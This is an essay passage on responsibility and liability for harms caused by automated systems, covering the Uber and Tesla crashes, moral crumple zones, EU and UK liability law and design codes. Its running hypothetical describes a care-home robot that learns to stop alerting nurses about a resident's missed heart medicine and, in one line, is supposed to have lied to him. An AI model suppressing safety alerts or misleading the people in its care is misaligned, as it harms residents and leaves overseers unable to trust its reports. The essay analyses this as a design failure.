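The most useful rule is that blame does not shrink when more people share it, because this removes the excuse that somebody else was also involved. If two nurses both see a resident choking and neither helps, each deserves as much blame as if she had been alone. Damages work differently, because a court that divides a payment has to make the shares add up to 100 per cent, so a small share is poor evidence that someone did little wrong.

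The rules still depend on the words "foreseeable" and "knowingly," which are both difficult to apply. The first raises the dispute with Matthias again. The second is unclear in the nurses' case, because they knew they were clearing alerts but perhaps not that they were training the robot. Borenstein and colleagues raise a similar doubt about passengers in self-driving cars, who may not know when or how to intervene.

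### Blame and the nearest person

In practice, people are often quick to blame the wrong person, or only one of those responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that after accidents involving automated systems, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

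One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots suddenly in control of a plane whose speed readings had failed.

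These case studies show a pattern but not how common it is. Experiments support part of that pattern. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020). When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more.

The best-known example on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system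 was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone.

The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks of the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

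This largely fits Elish's account, though Vasquez was more than a scapegoat, since she had one safety task and neglected it. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that nearly always drove properly, and people are known to be bad at that. Neither Vasquez's fault nor Uber's excuses the other.

### The candidates in the care home

The night nurse is the most likely crumple zone, because she was nearest, her name is on the rota and the log shows that she dismissed alerts. But the robot sent her no alerts on the four evenings that mattered. She deserves some blame if she was taught that dismissing alerts makes the robot stop sending them, or if she saw that the man was feverish and didn't check on his tablets. Otherwise she has a good excuse. The man would bear most of the responsibility if he had been competent when he refused, but he was confused.

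The designers have a weaker excuse. Hospital staff have complained for decades about alarms so frequent that people ignore them, so the designers should have expected people to dismiss the robot's alerts. They could easily have prevented the robot from unlearning the alerts for dangerous medicines. Borenstein and colleagues distinguish designers, who make the higher-level decisions, from coders, who mostly implement what designers specify. A coder who implemented the learning as ordered deserves less blame, unless she noticed the danger and kept quiet.

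The Andersons would go further. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they write that machines lack the qualities that let us hold humans morally responsible, and that they ultimately want to blame a machine's unethical behaviour on the humans who designed and built it. This is a sensible starting point, because designers have the most control over what a robot can do, but it is too simple when other people set up and supervise the machine. If the care home had ignored clear instructions and switched off alerts to save the nurses' time, it would be unfair to blame the designers.

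The manufacturer is in the best position to explain what went wrong and to pay for it. It decides how long to test the robot and what to promise buyers. It may also receive data from hundreds of homes, so it could notice that alerts fade in all of them after three months, even if no single household would think this odd. It can correct the fault in every home with one update.

The care home, or a hospital in the same position, cannot transfer its duty to its residents by buying a machine. It chose the robot, set the staffing and could have checked once a week how many doses each resident had missed. A manager who never checked deserves blame even if the robot had a design fault.

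The robot is only causally responsible. Its owner can retrain or scrap it, and should if that would prevent another such case, but this is repair rather than punishment. The example has no true responsibility gap, since several people failed to do what they reasonably could have. A gap would be more plausible if everyone had taken sensible precautions and the robot had failed in a way nobody had ever seen. Even then, the family would need money for his care.

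### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics suggested one way to fund compensation. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. A company is already a legal person that can own money and pay compensation, although it has no mind. A robot with its own fund could also pay compensation, and a victim would not need to find out which of its many makers was at fault.

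More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal to give robots legal status in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots can do. They also argued that giving robots the status of human beings would imply giving them human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. They thought the status of a company did not fit either, because human beings direct a company.

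Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also objected in 2017 that people could use the robot to avoid liability. Suppose the man's care costs €200,000 and the robot's fund contains €50,000. If the manufacturer or the home must pay the other €150,000, the robot's legal status has achieved little. If they don't have to, that status gives them a cheap way to limit their liability and less reason to make the robot safe. Compulsory insurance would pay the victim quickly without making the robot a legal person.

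The European Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic personhood in October 2020, when it stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. EU law does not recognise electronic persons.

### Liability law in the EU and Britain

The EU is about to replace its main law on compensation for harm from products, a directive from 1985. The new Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, so on 5 December it did not yet apply to any robot. Robots already on the market will remain under the 1985 directive.

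Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, explains that the new directive explicitly covers AI systems, and that a manufacturer can be liable even if the defect comes from learning after the sale. The 1985 directive already let victims claim without proving negligence, although Singh presents this as an advance in the new one. Under both directives, the victim has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them.

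The new directive makes a defect and its causal link to the harm easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers could help the family, who could hardly work out from a neural network why the alerts stopped.

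Part of the gap that Matthias described remains as a legal defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. This defence should not help the maker of the medicine robot, because the way alerts fade is easy to discover. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. A resident who finds out that the robot lied to him about his tablets has no claim under the directive if he suffered no such damage.

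In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included a claim against the care home. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the family's claim against the home would depend on national rules, which differ between countries. According to Singh, an analysis for the European Parliament has recommended strict liability for operators, with compulsory insurance.

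Britain has gone further, though only for vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for things such as insurance and must take over when the vehicle gives a proper signal to do so. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information. The Act thus makes a company accept responsibility in advance, and it protects the person in the driver's seat from taking the blame for the system's driving.

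Most of this is not yet in force. The Act became law in May 2024 but needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. No similar law covers robots in British care homes, where a claim would rest on negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

### The verdict against Tesla

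The Benavides case is the most prominent recent test of how a jury divides responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

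In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury set total compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

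The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not customary in 2019 and that the car met or exceeded every industry standard. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that everyone knows drivers must watch the road. According to Law360, an expert for Tesla testified at the trial that McGee had overridden Autopilot for the last 75 seconds.

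These are serious points about McGee's fault, and the jury accepted them by making him mainly responsible, but they are weaker as a defence of Tesla's design. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a car with a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. The danger was also known, as a Tesla driver had died while using Autopilot in May 2016. In 2017, two years before McGee's crash, Borenstein and colleagues wrote about drivers who trusted the system too much and stopped watching the road, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

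The Chamber's best argument is that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, since the plaintiffs claimed that only a car with Autopilot needed these features. That would be a bad result if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But a feature can also create a new danger. A nurse who knows that a robot will tell her about missed tablets may stop checking for them herself, so the robot's maker has to take more care about alerts than the maker of a pill box without them.

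The appeal also concerns the amount of punitive damages, which Florida limits to three times the compensation. The Chamber would count only Tesla's share of the compensation, for a limit of about $128 million, while Judge Bloom counted the whole $129 million, for a limit of $387 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the award. The Chamber's summary of the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last updated in July.

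Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that jurors might more readily blame designers when a company markets its product as part of an "autonomous" future. The verdict is consistent with that and is a partial exception to Elish's pattern. But a single verdict from one state is weak evidence of a trend, and the appeals court may still reverse it.

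### What a design code adds

One way a written code can help a court or an inquiry is by supplying a standard of care, the level of care a reasonable designer would take. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci found that AI lacked such a standard. With a clause such as "The robot must not learn to withhold alerts about medicines marked as dangerous to miss", nobody has to reconstruct years later what a careful designer would have done. Even a voluntary code can be evidence of the standard, although a court need not follow it.

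The same clause is evidence of what was foreseeable. A designer cannot easily claim that nobody could have expected alerts to fade if the profession had already written a rule against it. A company's own risk assessment is stronger evidence because it shows what that company knew. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise companies against writing risks down, so a code should make the assessment a duty and treat its absence as a fault.

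A code can also require records that let people trace what happened, as the Chinese research guidelines do. The Tesla trial showed how much can depend on such records. According to Law360, a Tesla engineer could not explain how Autopilot data about the crash had disappeared for good. The Washington Post reported that a specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered data from the car's own computer, which Kushner (2026), in *Paint It Black*, describes as the missing data that revealed what happened. A family suing a care home is unlikely to find a specialist who can do the same.

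In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which would log a robot's sensor data, decisions and actions. The medicine robot's black box would need to record the alerts the robot decided not to send as well as those it sent, because otherwise the log of the four evenings would be blank.

Danielson used the example of vehicle data recorders to argue that responsibility should shape engineering from the start. Wallach and Allen thought that accountability after a harm was important, but that addressing it did not solve the main technical problem of building machines that assess the effects of their actions. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson answered that the institutions that assign responsibility can decisively shape what engineers should build. Trucks increasingly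 carried data recorders but few private cars did, which he attributed to who owns them. A fleet company wants to know what its drivers did, whereas a private owner has little interest in a device whose data may be used against him. Engineers therefore have to design a recorder that fits the way people allocate responsibility, as well as one that is sturdy and accurate.

Law can change that allocation, and since July 2024 the EU has required event data recorders in all new cars. In a care home, the robot's owner resembles the fleet company, and the nurse resembles the truck driver. If the home chooses what to record, it may record every alert a nurse dismisses but less about staffing or the settings managers change. The records would then help make the nurse a crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. A code can prevent this by requiring records of management's settings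 and the manufacturer's updates, and giving residents' families and investigators a right to see the relevant parts.

A code can also protect the wrong people if complying with it is enough to escape blame. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that met the safety standards of its time but whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. The philosopher Richard De George treated such standards as a minimum and put the main responsibility for correcting problems on regulators. Borenstein and colleagues disagree, because standards lag behind new technology. They want manufacturers to test self-driving cars in monitored trials before selling them, as drug companies must test new medicines, and to show that the cars will not make roads less safe. They also want engineers to share responsibility for those trials, even under pressure from managers.

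The Chamber's brief relies heavily on the claim that Florida courts typically do not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met all industry standards. This position has some merit, because a company that followed the rules in good faith is less likely to have been reckless, and fewer companies would adopt a code that offered no legal benefit. But manufacturers who help write a standard have a reason to keep it low if meeting it protects them from punitive damages.

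The new EU directive handles this better, by treating breach and compliance differently. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that it was defective. Meeting the requirements counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not prove that the product was safe. A design code could do the same. Suppose its clause about alerts covered only medicines that a doctor had marked, and the doctor had forgotten to mark the heart tablet. The manufacturer would have complied, but it should still have to explain why it did nothing when its own data showed a resident refusing the tablet four evenings in a row.
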